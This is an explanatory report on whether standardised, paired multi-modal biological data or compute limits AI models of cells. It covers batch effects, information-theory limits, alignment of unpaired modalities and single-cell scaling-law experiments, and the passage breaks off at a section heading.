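# Standardised multi-modal data versus compute as the limit on biological AI

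## The claim, and the data and models it is about

A biological foundation model is a large neural network that researchers train once on broad biological data, such as gene activity in millions of cells or microscope images of tissue, and then reuse for many tasks. Much of the current work aims at a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Building one takes both data and compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run the model. Language models have improved for years as developers added more of both, but in biology, researchers disagree about which is now in short supply.

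A common view is that a shortage of uniform data, with several properties recorded on the same sample, limits AI models of cells and tissues more than a shortage of compute does. Scientists at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and its Biohub research institutes make this case most fully in *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data* (Aevermann, Califano and colleagues, 2025). They call data "a bottleneck", argue that no single kind of measurement will be enough to understand cells, and say that biology lacks the standards to combine its large datasets. Companies that generate their own tissue data agree. Bioptimus (2026) said, when it announced an atlas of patient tissue with the instrument maker 10x Genomics, that biology has long lacked standardised, high-quality data on the scale available for language models. An employee of Noetik, a Californian company that models tumours,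 wrote in Owl Posting's *Joining Noetik* that he would "bet on data quality over quantity".

Some of these people have a stake in the answer. Biohub funds and produces data, and its partners in *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) are also funders. 10x Genomics sells the instruments. Noetik licenses models built on its tumour collection, including to the drug company GSK in a deal worth $50 million, according to Latent Space's *Training Transformers to solve 95% failure rate of Cancer Trials*. But public bodies with no data to sell have said similar things. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls the ability to standardise and combine biological data critical to training AI models, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025)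 recommends that US agencies pay for standardised, curated datasets.

Hardly anyone on this side thinks compute is unimportant. The National Academies also want agencies to fund AI hardware, because many researchers lack it, and Biohub (2026) is contributing large-scale computing to its data initiative. The comparison between data and compute is usually implicit. Carr, who heads data science at Biohub, comes closest to making it explicit in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery*, where he writes that new model designs let the field use more compute, but that there is no "internet's worth of data in biology".

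### What the models learn to do

Single-cell RNA sequencing supplies most of the data for models of cells. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then reads the mRNA to build a protein. The method breaks the cell open, destroying it, and counts the RNA molecules from each gene. This gives roughly 20,000 counts per cell, most of them zero. Their sum, the UMI count, is the number of distinct RNA molecules detected, and it indicates how sensitive the measurement was. (A UMI, or unique molecular identifier, is a tag that keeps copies of the same molecule from being counted separately.) Where the UMI count is low, many of the zeros are for genes whose RNA was missed, so a gene with a count of zero may still have been active.

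For a B cell, a kind of white blood cell, the list shows activity in CD79A, CD79B and MS4A1, which are typical of B cells, and little or none in genes typical of other blood cells. The training program hides some of the values, including the one for MS4A1, and the model predicts them from the rest. The program measures the error, for instance as the average squared difference between predicted and measured values, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. After millions of cells, the model has learned which genes tend to rise and fall together, and in which circumstances. Nobody needs to label the cells, because the hidden values serve as the answers.

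Researchers train the model to predict hidden genes in order to get its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent cells. The predictions themselves are of little use. Similar cells should get similar embeddings, and a small amount of further training can turn the embeddings into predictions of cell type or drug response. Using the model on a new task without further training is called zero-shot use.

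The exercise has many variations. According to Owl Posting's *How do you use a virtual cell to do something actually useful?*, Noetik's OCTO-VC model has to reconstruct all the RNA values of one cell in a tumour from those of a few neighbouring cells. *Towards multimodal foundation models in molecular cell biology* (Cui, Tejada-Lapuerta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that crosses modalities, or kinds of measurement, in which the model would predict a cell's proteins from its mRNA. This training requires measurements of both from the same cells.

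### What each measurement sees and misses

| Modality | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell RNA sequencing | RNA from each gene, cell by cell | The cell's position in the tissue; its proteins |
| Bulk RNA sequencing | Total RNA from a whole piece of tissue | Which cells the RNA came from |
| Chromatin accessibility (ATAC-seq) | Which stretches of DNA are open to the proteins that control genes | How much RNA or protein results |
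| Spatial transcriptomics | RNA at known positions in a tissue section | Depending on the platform, genes outside a chosen panel, or the borders between cells |
| Spatial proteomics | Proteins at known positions in a tissue section | Every protein for which the panel has no antibody |
| Mass spectrometry | Proteins, their chemical modifications, small molecules | Usually position, and differences between single cells |
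| H&E image | Shapes and arrangement of cells, coloured with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine stains of pathology | Gene and protein activity, unless it changes how the tissue looks |
| Live imaging | Change over time | All but a few labelled molecules |

Most of these methods kill the cell or need dead tissue, so they capture only one moment. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) treats this as the real problem. No instrument is at once fast, harmless to the cell and broad in what it measures, and Plesa thinks the field needs better instruments more than it needs more of the same kind of data.

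The supply of data is also very uneven across data types. Cui and colleagues found that CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell data, had grown from about 30 million to 93 million cells in a year but held only about 200,000 human cells with chromatin accessibility data. A model trained on the available data therefore mostly models RNA.

This matters because RNA is a mediocre stand-in for protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions and are what most drugs bind. According to *Relating transcriptomics to protein abundance reveals self‐driven versus interactor‐driven proteins*, mRNA levels explain roughly 40% of the variation in protein levels across large datasets, a correlation of about 0.63. For single cells, *CIPHER-seq enables intracellular multimodal profiling of cytokine responses in single immune cells* gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.4, which correspond to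 1% to 16% of the variation. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because some studies correlate across the genes in a sample and others follow one gene across many samples or cells.

Part of the gap is biological. Cells read some mRNAs far more often than others, and some proteins last for days while others disappear within the hour. In the tumour data behind *Pan-cancer proteogenomic interrogation of the Ubiquitin Proteasome System*, mRNA and protein levels agreed best for genes involved in basic metabolism. The relation was often weak or even inverse for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) and signalling molecules, which are especially useful to know about when predicting a drug response. In the B cell example above, a model could predict the hidden MS4A1 value correctly and still mislead about CD20, the surface protein that MS4A1 carries the instructions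 for and that several cancer drugs target. *An integrated approach for analyzing spatially resolved multi-omics datasets* notes that cells make several versions of MS4A1 mRNA and that some of them translate poorly.

The rest of the gap is measurement noise, particularly in single cells, and noise is not a reason to add a modality. The whole RNA profile may also be more informative about a protein than that protein's own mRNA. *Machine learning predictions surpass individual mRNAs* found that its predictions were a better guide to single-cell protein levels than the matching mRNA alone. Only experiments can settle how much a direct protein measurement adds to a model that already has the RNA.

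### What "paired" means

A paired measurement records two or more modalities on the same cell, tissue or patient. Some laboratory methods read RNA and surface proteins, or RNA and chromatin, from the same cell. Pairing on tissue is often looser. In *Foundation models of cell and tissue biology*, Padron, Bear and colleagues describe how Noetik takes its protein and H&E images from one tissue section and its spatial RNA from a serial section, a neighbouring slice of the same block. The two slices show much the same structures, but many of the individual cells differ. Pairing by patient is looser still, because the modalities may come from different pieces of a tumour. Image-like data also needs co-registration, which aligns the maps so that the same coordinates refer to the same spot in each. An error in this step pairs one cell's RNA with another cell's protein.

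Researchers often use paired data as ground truth, meaning direct measurements treated as the correct answer when training or testing a model. These measurements also contain errors. Bioptimus' *From Fragments to Maps* (2026) points out that even repeated measurements of the same tissue section do not correlate perfectly, so a model that predicted the underlying biology without error would still score well below 1.

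### How a laboratory gets into the data

A batch effect is a difference in data caused by how, where or when samples were processed, rather than by their biology. For example, two hospitals could get different data from identical lung tumours because they processed the samples differently.

Differences start at collection. Once the surgeon cuts the blood supply, the cells begin to starve, switch on stress genes and lose RNA. One hospital preserves the tissue after ten minutes and the other after an hour. Fixation, usually in formalin, preserves the tissue's structure but damages its RNA to a degree that depends on how long the tissue soaks. The block may then sit in storage for years. In 10x Genomics' *Owkin and UNIL collaborators discuss the MOSAIC study*, a scientist who tested several methods on such stored material says its RNA quality is often very poor.

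A technician then cuts thin sections and stains them. A thicker section, fresher dye or an extra minute of staining makes the same tissue look darker. Common protocols for staining proteins inside cells also often degrade RNA, according to *CIPHER-seq*, which matters if the laboratory wants to measure both in one sample. The number of RNA molecules the laboratory detects depends on the chemistry and on how deeply it sequences. Spatial transcriptomics platforms also differ in which genes they measure and in how many zeros they return, as *Unified integration of spatial transcriptomics across platforms with LLOKI* explains. Finally, a scanner photographs the stained slide, and each make of scanner reproduces colour and sharpness differently, which adds to the visible differences between the data from two identical tumours.

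A model can improve at the hide-and-predict exercise by learning these differences. If one hospital's delay raises the expression of a dozen stress genes together, a model that can identify the hospital from six of them will predict the other six more accurately.

The problem is worse when a technical factor and a biological one vary together, which is called confounding. Suppose the first hospital is a referral centre that sees mostly advanced cancers, and the second sees mostly early ones. A model might then separate advanced from early tumours by the shade of the dye. If the two factors always vary together, no software can separate their effects from the data alone. Noetik tries to avoid confounding through the design of its slides. Padron and colleagues place small cores from many tumours on shared slides, arranged so that patient biology does not vary with batch, and the cores on a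 slide go through the later steps together. This does not remove differences introduced at the hospital, before the tissue reached Noetik.

Standardised data, in the strict sense, come from the same protocol, instruments and controls, with the same metadata (the record of where each sample came from and how it was handled). Data from different protocols in a common file format are only harmonised. They are easier to load into a training run but still have their batch effects, so evidence that one kind of data helps is not evidence that the other does. The proposals for better data mix the two. Most of the data standards Aevermann and colleagues propose are file formats and metadata rules, though they also want common quality checks and plan to measure a shared tissue type in most experiments. Bioptimus wants the participating hospitals to contribute samples under standardised protocols and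 is starting with a single spatial platform.

### The claim in four parts

Aevermann and colleagues do not say how one would measure a bottleneck. A workable definition is the input whose increase would improve performance most for a given cost. Fix a task and a score. For each input, ask how much the score would rise if one spent a further sum on that input and left the others as they were:

gain per unit of cost = (rise in score) ÷ (extra money spent)

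The bottleneck is the input that improves a model's score most per dollar. Suppose a million dollars of extra compute would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.51, and a million dollars of new tissue data would raise it from 0.50 to 0.54. Data would then be the bottleneck, but if they cost ten times as much for the same gain, compute would be. The bottleneck can therefore change with prices and from one task to another. It can also change as a model grows, since a larger model may be able to use data that a small one could not. Paired measurements are scarce, but they limit the models only if having more of them would help.

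On this definition the claim comes apart into four statements that experiments can test:

1. More compute alone gives little. With the data held fixed, larger models or longer training barely raise the score.
2. More data of the same kind give little. Adding further cells from the same modality and the usual mix of laboratories barely raises it either.
3. Uniform production helps. For the same amount of data, a model does better when the samples went through one protocol than when they went through many.
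4. Pairing modalities helps. A model does better with several modalities from the same samples than with one modality, or with the same modalities from unrelated samples.

Each could be true without the others. Extra compute might give little because the models have seen too few cells, in which case more ordinary RNA data would fix the problem, and it would not need to be uniform or paired. Some of the best-known statements of the claim are compatible with this, because they are mainly about quantity and coverage. Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, asks for "orders of magnitude more data", and Chan (2026), in *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures*, stresses that nobody has ever observed most of what cells do. Equally, more cells might give little because present models are too small to use them, and then more compute would be worth buying.

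Uniform production might help even with RNA data alone. Pairing might help even if each hospital used its own methods, because the link between a tumour's image and its RNA holds within each sample. For some purposes, the opposite of the third statement could even be true, because a model trained only on one laboratory's data may fail on data from others, while one trained on unstandardised data from fifty hospitals might learn to ignore differences in dye.

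## Theory: what more computing power cannot recover from data

A model cannot learn a fact that its training data do not contain, however much compute it has. Mathematical arguments can show when a fact is missing. It may be missing because the instrument failed to record it, because a difference between laboratories masks it, or because it concerns how two properties combine and nobody measured both on the same cells. Each argument rests on assumptions, and where these fail, a model can sometimes learn more than the argument allows.

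### Information the instrument lost

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a measurement can add information about the thing measured. Call the state of the cell X, the measurement Y, and whatever a program computes from the measurement Z. If Z depends on the cell only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) states the theorem for any transformation of the data, so it covers neural networks of every size.

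Suppose a gene is active in half of all cells, and sequencing detects its RNA in only half of the cells where it is active. An inactive gene always gives a count of zero. A quarter of the cells then have a count above zero, and the gene is active in a third of the rest. The gene's true state carries 1 bit of information, but the count provides only 0.31 bits of it. The best any model can do from this count alone is to call the gene active only where the count is above zero, which is right for 75% of cells.

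Models usually have more than one count to work with. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) qualifies the theorem as holding "in the absence of additional information sources". Suppose the same sequencing run reliably measures a second gene, which is also active in half of all cells, and the two genes are in the same state in 90% of cells. A model given this information can call the first gene active whenever its own count is above zero or the second gene is active, and it will be right for 92.5% of cells. But the model cannot learn the 90% figure from the insensitive data, because a gene that was active half as often and always detected would produce exactly the same counts. The figure has to come from another source, such as a dataset from a more sensitive instrument.

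Knowledge from other datasets helps real models. In *scAnyOmics* (2026), Song, Du and colleagues trained a model to predict the RNA, surface proteins and open chromatin of blood cells from one another. In one version, the model also learned to reproduce the embeddings of UCE, a foundation model of RNA data from many tissues and species. This raised the median correlation between predicted and measured levels by 0.07 to 0.14 in all six tasks where the target was RNA or protein. The median correlation for predicting protein from RNA was still only 0.25. At least one donor contributed cells to both training and testing, so scores on new donors could be lower.

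However, other datasets show what cells are usually like. In the two-gene example, the remaining errors are all for cells in which the two genes disagree, and a researcher studying an unusual tumour may care most about those cells. Similarly, the blood-cell model's predictions for the proteins CD19, CD3 and CD14 separated the main groups of cells well but were less accurate about differences within a group.

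The inequality sets a ceiling on performance but does not show how far below it present models are, and computation can make existing information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. Decrypting it adds no information in the theorem's sense, but nobody can tell what the text is about without decrypting it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about BERT, an early language model, whose embeddings contain exactly as much information about any task as the original sentences but are much more useful to other models. A larger cell model might likewise find patterns in existing RNA counts that smaller ones miss. The first part of the claim, that more compute alone gives little, therefore needs evidence from experiments.

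### Differences between laboratories

A simple model of a batch effect treats it as an amount that a laboratory adds to all its measurements:

measured value = biology + batch shift + cell noise

The batch shift is the same for every cell from one laboratory, while the noise differs from cell to cell. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation (SD) of 1 across laboratories, and the noise has an SD of 2 across cells. A researcher wants to know how much a gene's activity differs between healthy and diseased tissue.

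Suppose one laboratory measures 10,000 healthy cells and another measures 10,000 diseased cells. Averaging over so many cells removes nearly all the noise, but it leaves both shifts in place. The variance of the estimated difference is

1² + 1² + 2²/10,000 + 2²/10,000 ≈ 2.0008

and its square root, the SD, is about 1.41. If the true difference were 0.5, this study would get its direction wrong more than a third of the time. With a million cells in each laboratory, the SD would still be 1.41.

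Now suppose that 20 laboratories each measure 100 healthy and 100 diseased cells, and each subtracts one average from the other. Both of a laboratory's averages contain the same shift, so it cancels and leaves only the noise, with a variance of 2 × 2²/2,000 = 0.004 and an SD of about 0.06. This design uses 4,000 cells, a fifth as many as the first. It follows the principle of blocking, one of three that R. A. Fisher set out in 1935, and *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* notes that blocking is often the hardest to follow.

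The result depends on the shift being the same for healthy and diseased cells. Slow preservation, for example, might damage the RNA of dying tumour cells more than that of healthy cells. The last column of the table assumes that the shifts for healthy and diseased cells within a laboratory differ by a random amount with an SD of 0.5.

| Design | Total cells | SD if the shift is the same for both conditions | SD if it differs by condition |
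|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory per condition, 10,000 cells each | 20,000 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ten laboratories per condition, 200 cells each | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One laboratory measuring both conditions, 2,000 cells of each | 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Twenty laboratories measuring both conditions, 100 cells of each | 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

In the last column, adding cells barely improves any of the designs, but adding laboratories helps. If the extra damage to diseased tissue is the same in every laboratory, adding laboratories doesn't help either, and all 20 will get the same wrong answer.

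Shifts may also multiply measurements instead of adding to them. If one laboratory detects half as many molecules as another, a difference of 10 molecules becomes a difference of 5, and subtraction within each laboratory does not correct this. Taking logarithms first corrects it, because the constant ratio becomes a constant difference that subtraction can remove. But logarithms cannot restore molecules that a laboratory missed completely, so this method works badly for genes with many zero counts.

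A common protocol would make the shifts smaller. If it cut their SD from 1 to 0.2, the error of the first design would fall from 1.41 to 0.28. Measuring both conditions in each laboratory reduces the error further, even without a common protocol. When this is impossible, laboratories can include a shared reference, as in *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data*, which uses identical reference samples in every batch. If both laboratories in the first design also measured 10,000 cells of the same reference tissue, each could subtract its reference average, and the error would fall to 0.04. The plan by Aevermann and colleagues to measure a shared tissue type in most experiments follows the same logic. The subtraction works only if the shift affects the reference and the samples equally.

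Ordinary samples can sometimes serve as the reference, because most tissues share some cell types. *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction* (Song, Chan and Wei, 2020) proves when this is enough. If one batch contains cell types 1 and 2 and another contains types 3 and 4, no method can separate the batch effect from the biology. But the two effects can be separated if the batches form a connected network in which each link joins two batches that share at least two cell types. Batches that share no cell types can then be compared through the batches that link them.

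Two shared types are needed because the program starts without cell-type labels. T cells and B cells, for example, differ by a certain amount for each gene. If the program finds a pair of groups in each batch with the same pattern of differences, it can identify them as the same two types and calculate the shift between batches. The proof assumes that shifts are additive on a logarithmic scale, that differences between cell types stay constant across batches, and that sequencing misses strongly active genes less often than weakly active ones.

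Removing the batch shift can also remove the effect of a disease. Suppose all the healthy donors are in one batch and all the patients in another, and the disease raises a gene's expression by the same amount in every cell type. The differences between cell types do not change, so the program will treat the disease's effect as part of the batch shift and remove it. Only effects that vary between cell types can remain in the corrected data.

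Correction can also go wrong when the mix of cells differs. If T cells make up 80% of one laboratory's cells and 20% of the other's, the average activity of T cell genes should differ between the two. A program that forces the averages to agree will erase a real difference. McCarter (2026), in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, therefore compares only cells that researchers have already labelled as the same type. If a batch effect differs between cell types, McCarter thinks researchers should not combine the batches. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, take a similar view of brain scans. If one site scanned adolescents and adults and another scanned adults and elderly people, they would estimate the batch effect from the adults alone. If the sites' age ranges did not overlap, their method would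 give no estimate.

Confounding can lead a neural network to learn which study a sample came from instead of the biological difference it was trained to detect. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) trained a network on 3D scans of 5,814 mouse skulls from 23 studies to tell mutant mice from normal ones. The network classified 87.2% of the test skulls correctly, but a classifier given only the study each skull came from scored 87.4%. Most of the normal mice came from studies that contained no mutants, so recognising the study was usually enough to predict the label. The network called 68% of normal mice mutants when they came from the same studies as mutants, compared with 4% of the other normal mice.

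A second network had to name the mutated gene. Of its 20 errors, 18 were between genes from the same study and the same strain of mouse. It often confused three genes from one family, as a network that had learned to recognise skull shape might, but the data for all three came from a single study.

### Properties measured on different cells

Suppose that one experiment finds marker A on half the cells in a tissue, and another experiment, on different cells from the same tissue, finds marker B on half. How many cells carry both? If the same cells carry A and B, the answer is 50%. If every cell carries exactly one of them, it is 0%, and if the markers are independent, it is 25%. All these tissues would give identical results in both experiments, even with a billion cells in each. In general, if the markers are present in shares a and b of the cells, the share with both can lie anywhere between

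max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The range is sometimes narrower. If one marker is on 90% of cells and another is on 80%, then between 70% and 80% of cells have both. Where the range is wide, a few paired measurements narrow it more than any number of unpaired ones. If 25% of cells have both markers, measuring both on 400 cells will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true share. This matters for treatment because a drug that binds only to cells with both markers would be useless if no cell had both.

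*Learning the joint distribution of two sequences* (2022) defines a model as identifiable without paired data if matching the distribution of each modality separately guarantees that it also matches their joint distribution. This guarantee fails when half the cells have markers, unless something else links the datasets.

Shared anchor features are one such link. Suppose both experiments also record cell type, and there are two equally common types. Each marker is on 90% of cells of the first type and 10% of cells of the second. The share of cells with both markers must then be 80% to 90% in the first type and 0% to 10% in the second, or 40% to 50% overall. Recording cell type has removed most of the uncertainty, but exactly how often the markers occur together within each type is still unknown. The calculation also assumes that the cell type labels mean the same thing in both experiments.

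*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) points out that when datasets have no features in common, they can be aligned only by their shape, meaning the distances between cells and how densely the cells are packed. Optimal transport searches for the matching between two sets that has the lowest total cost. For single-cell data of this kind, the cost is usually low when cells that are close together in one modality are matched to cells that are close together in the other. The method therefore assumes that the cells form the same shape in both modalities, and that this shape can be matched to itself in only one way.

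The marker example violates the second assumption. Each dataset contains two groups of equal size, positive and negative. Matching positives to positives preserves all the distances, but so does matching positives to negatives. The method will therefore report that either 50% or 0% of cells carry both markers, and the distances give no reason to prefer one answer. If the markers are independent, the correct figure is 25%, and the matching that produces it distorts the distances more than any other.

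Real tissues can be ambiguous in the same way. Zhou, Cao and Lu (2025), in *Securing diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data against ambiguous mapping*, point to the cell cycle, in which cells form a ring that fits another ring at any rotation. They tested five alignment methods on datasets with known pairs. On a dataset of skin cells turning into stem cells, all five methods sometimes matched the sequence backwards, pairing the starting cells of one modality with the finished cells of the other. One method was reliably correct on a second dataset but always failed on a third. Without the known pairs, a user could not have told which alignments were wrong.

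In *Diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data*, Xu and McCord (2022) created an easier test by splitting the genes in one RNA dataset into two artificial modalities. Each of six methods still mismatched cell types in at least one of five scenarios. When they gave one of the methods some cells with known pairs, it succeeded in all but one scenario. According to *BASILISC* (2026), developers already use paired data like this to train models that then align unpaired datasets. A model may therefore need only some of its data to be paired, although Xu and McCord warn that it can still misalign cell types absent from the paired cells.

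Theory does allow success without any pairs. Sturma, Drton and colleagues (2023), in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning*, consider hidden factors, such as the activity of a biological pathway, that influence both modalities. Their method first separates the factors within each modality and then matches those with the same distribution. A pathway that is strongly active in a few cells and quiet in the rest, for example, has a lopsided distribution that the method could recognise in both datasets. They prove that this recovers how the modalities vary together if the following hold:

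- Each measurement is a linear mixture of the factors, and each modality keeps enough detail to separate them.
- The random influences behind the factors are independent of one another.
- No two of these influences have the same distribution, even after a change of sign, and none is symmetric.

The third condition nearly always holds in theory, since two distributions chosen at random will differ. The two markers violate it because both have the same symmetric distribution. With finite data, a difference may be too small to detect, and in that case more unpaired cells would help. *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures* (2024) proves a related result, which requires the modality-specific parts to relate to the shared part in sufficiently different ways.

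Both proofs cover linear mixtures, which are at best an approximation for cells. Neural networks are more flexible, which makes the answer less certain. *scMRDR* (2025), which uses a neural network to separate shared from modality-specific information, acknowledges that the separation is not unique without further constraints.

Pairing does not remove confounding, however. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) examines 90,000 bone marrow cells in which RNA and surface proteins were measured together. Donor, site and batch had affected both measurements. A model trained to find what the two modalities share will learn these effects along with the biology.

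### Can variety replace uniformity?

There is a good argument for collecting training data from many laboratories. In the last column of the table above, a single laboratory measuring both conditions had an error of 0.50, while 20 laboratories using the same number of cells had an error of 0.13. The single laboratory measures the difference between the conditions under its own protocol. If that protocol distorts the difference, repeating it exactly will not reveal the distortion.

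The same applies to which features a model learns to rely on. Suppose a model has to tell advanced tumours from early ones and can use either dye shade or cell shape. In one hospital, the slides of advanced tumours happen to be darker, so both features work. Across 20 hospitals, darker slides go with advanced tumours in some and early tumours in others, while cell shape indicates the stage in the same way in all of them, so training on all 20 will favour cell shape.

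Some theory supports this. *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity* (2023) splits a cell's embedding into one part that depends on the environment, such as the laboratory, and another that does not. It proves that, under certain assumptions about their distributions, the data determine both parts up to a harmless recoding. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar result by Shrestha and Fu for sources that share content but differ in style. Their proof relies on matching the distribution of content across sources. Hospitals would therefore need to see similar mixes of patients, but a referral centre and a local clinic do not.

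Variety among laboratories also helps little if each one studies something different. Training on mouse skulls from 23 studies did not make the network ignore which study a skull came from, because that information helped it predict the right answer. If each laboratory measures only one condition, the laboratories' shifts still average out, but slowly. With the numbers used earlier, matching the error of 0.06 would take about 500 laboratories per condition. And if darker slides go with advanced tumours in every hospital, training does not penalise a model for using the shade.

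Even with a better design, a model may not generalise to new laboratories. Schuler and Schuler selected 924 skulls from seven studies so that study, strain, sex and stage of life no longer predicted which mice were mutants. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained network scored 0.77 to 0.79 on new skulls from the same studies, but only 0.63 to 0.65 on skulls from studies left out of training. The drop does not prove that the network still relied on technical differences, because there were only seven studies and different mutations may change the skull in different ways.

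They could not settle the question because the collection does not record the scanner, session or batch. A model meant to ignore these factors needs enough information to tell their effects apart from biology, so laboratories that keep their own protocols would still have to agree on what to record.

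## Experiments that increase the number of cells, the model size and the compute

The first two parts of the claim are that more compute helps little if the data stay the same, and that more data of the same kind also helps little. Researchers test this by training a series of models that differ only in size or only in the amount of training data. The range of model and dataset sizes they can test has grown fast. The An Lab at Korea University recalls that a training set of 30 million cells counted as large two years ago. Developers have since trained scPRINT-2 on 350 million cells from 16 species and built C2S-Scale with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size).

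### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The loss is the error that the training program works to reduce, measured here on cells held out of training. The form most common for language models is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data, because cells vary at random and instruments add noise. The middle term is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the part due to limited data. Researchers find A, B, E and the two exponents by fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

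The formula has no separate term for compute because the number of parameters (N) and the amount of data (D) determine it. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so doubling either one doubles the compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a larger model can therefore process fewer examples with the same compute, and that each compute budget has one best split between parameters and data. The limiting input is the one for which a 1% increase would lower the loss more. Under this formula, that is parameters if α × A/N^α is larger than β × B/D^β, and data if it is smaller.

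Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, fitted the formula to models of RNA data. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for single-cell models while varying size and data independently. Their program compresses each cell into eight codes, and the model learns to predict the next code in a series of cells of the same type. They trained models of 1.31 million to 83.9 million parameters on 38 million to 362 million cells, in 22 combinations, and obtained

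loss = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

The formula also predicted the loss of four more runs to within 0.5%. The table gives the losses it implies for the smallest and largest models.

| Model size | 38.1 million cells | 362 million cells | Unlimited cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 million parameters | 3.33 | 3.18 | 3.13 |
| 83.9 million parameters | 3.11 | 2.96 | 2.91 |
| Unlimited parameters | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.90 |

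The small model trained on 362 million cells is limited by its size. Adding 1% more parameters would lower its loss nearly six times as much as adding 1% more cells. For the large model trained on the same number of cells, adding 1% more cells would lower the loss about five times as much as adding 1% more parameters. Across the whole range, the best use of a tenfold increase in compute is to process 3.9 times as many cells with a model 2.6 times as large.

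D in this fit is the number of cells processed, including repeats, so the fit alone is not an argument for collecting more cells. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that the data axis of such a curve may count unique examples, processed examples or passes through the dataset. Sharipov and colleagues drew every run from one pool of about 160 million cells. Their longest run processed 1.01 billion, which is more than six passes through the pool, and its loss of 2.948 was slightly better than the predicted 2.960, so repeating the same cells was still helping. A laboratory in this position could lower its loss with more compute and no new sequencing, which is the opposite of what the first part of the claim predicts.

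### More cells

The most extensive experiment on the number of distinct cells supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 22.2 million cells to pretrain 400 models, then ran 6,400 experiments on them. The experiments covered both zero-shot use and fine-tuning (a short round of further training on the task itself). Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the training set sizes now in use. The researchers found "no clear data scaling laws" and advise developers to balance model size, data and compute instead of increasing all three indiscriminately.

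The result is mainly relevant to the second part of the claim. According to Sharipov and colleagues, the experiment covered five model designs but hardly varied the size of each, so it provides little evidence about the benefits of larger models.

The saturation point, the amount of data beyond which performance hardly improves, also depends on how one defines it. Suppose one defines it as the amount of pretraining data a model needs to reach 95% of the best score. If a model pretrained on the full collection identifies the type of 90% of cells correctly, the threshold is 85.5%. If a model without any pretraining already gets 85% right, a model pretrained on very little data will cross the threshold, even though 4.5 of the 5 percentage points that pretraining can add are still to come. This definition works better for tasks on which a model without pretraining does badly.

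Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026), in *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, found a similar plateau with Geneformer. This model represents a cell as a list of its genes ranked by activity and learns to predict hidden entries in the list. They trained the original model and a modified version, GF_CAB, which discourages the model from predicting the same gene twice in one cell. As they increased the training set from 10,000 to 30 million cells, accuracy in predicting hidden genes levelled off beyond about a million cells.

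The next test was whether the models could tell healthy hearts from two kinds of diseased heart, using cells from independently processed datasets. GF_CAB trained on 1 million cells did at least as well as the original Geneformer trained on 30 million. On two tasks built from the pretraining collection itself, the original model trained on 30 million cells did slightly better. So on new datasets, a change in design made up for a 30-fold cut in training data, but the larger training set still helped somewhat with cells like those used in pretraining.

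The million cells were a random sample of the 30 million. If a collection contains 500 studies of equal size, a random million includes about 2,000 cells from each and still covers nearly every tissue and disease in the collection. Chen, Schmidt and Henao acknowledge that this may favour their smaller datasets. A model trained on a million cells from only five studies might do much worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) varied the number of distinct cells while holding the amount of training fixed. Kendiukhov trained four versions of a model with 19 million parameters on 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 cells. Each version processed about 1.9 million cells in total, which meant about 85 passes through the smallest dataset and about 11 through the largest. The loss was nearly the same for all four versions.

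Kendiukhov does not take this as evidence that dataset size is unimportant, since the larger datasets got fewer passes, and says the experiments cannot locate the point at which scaling stops working. That caution is right for data in general, but the comparison is fair for someone with a fixed compute budget, and it shows almost no improvement from eight times as many distinct cells. The experiments were small, with 512 genes per cell, and the program assigned cells to the training and test sets individually, so cells from one donor could end up in both. That makes a small training set look better than it would on new donors.

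### Larger models

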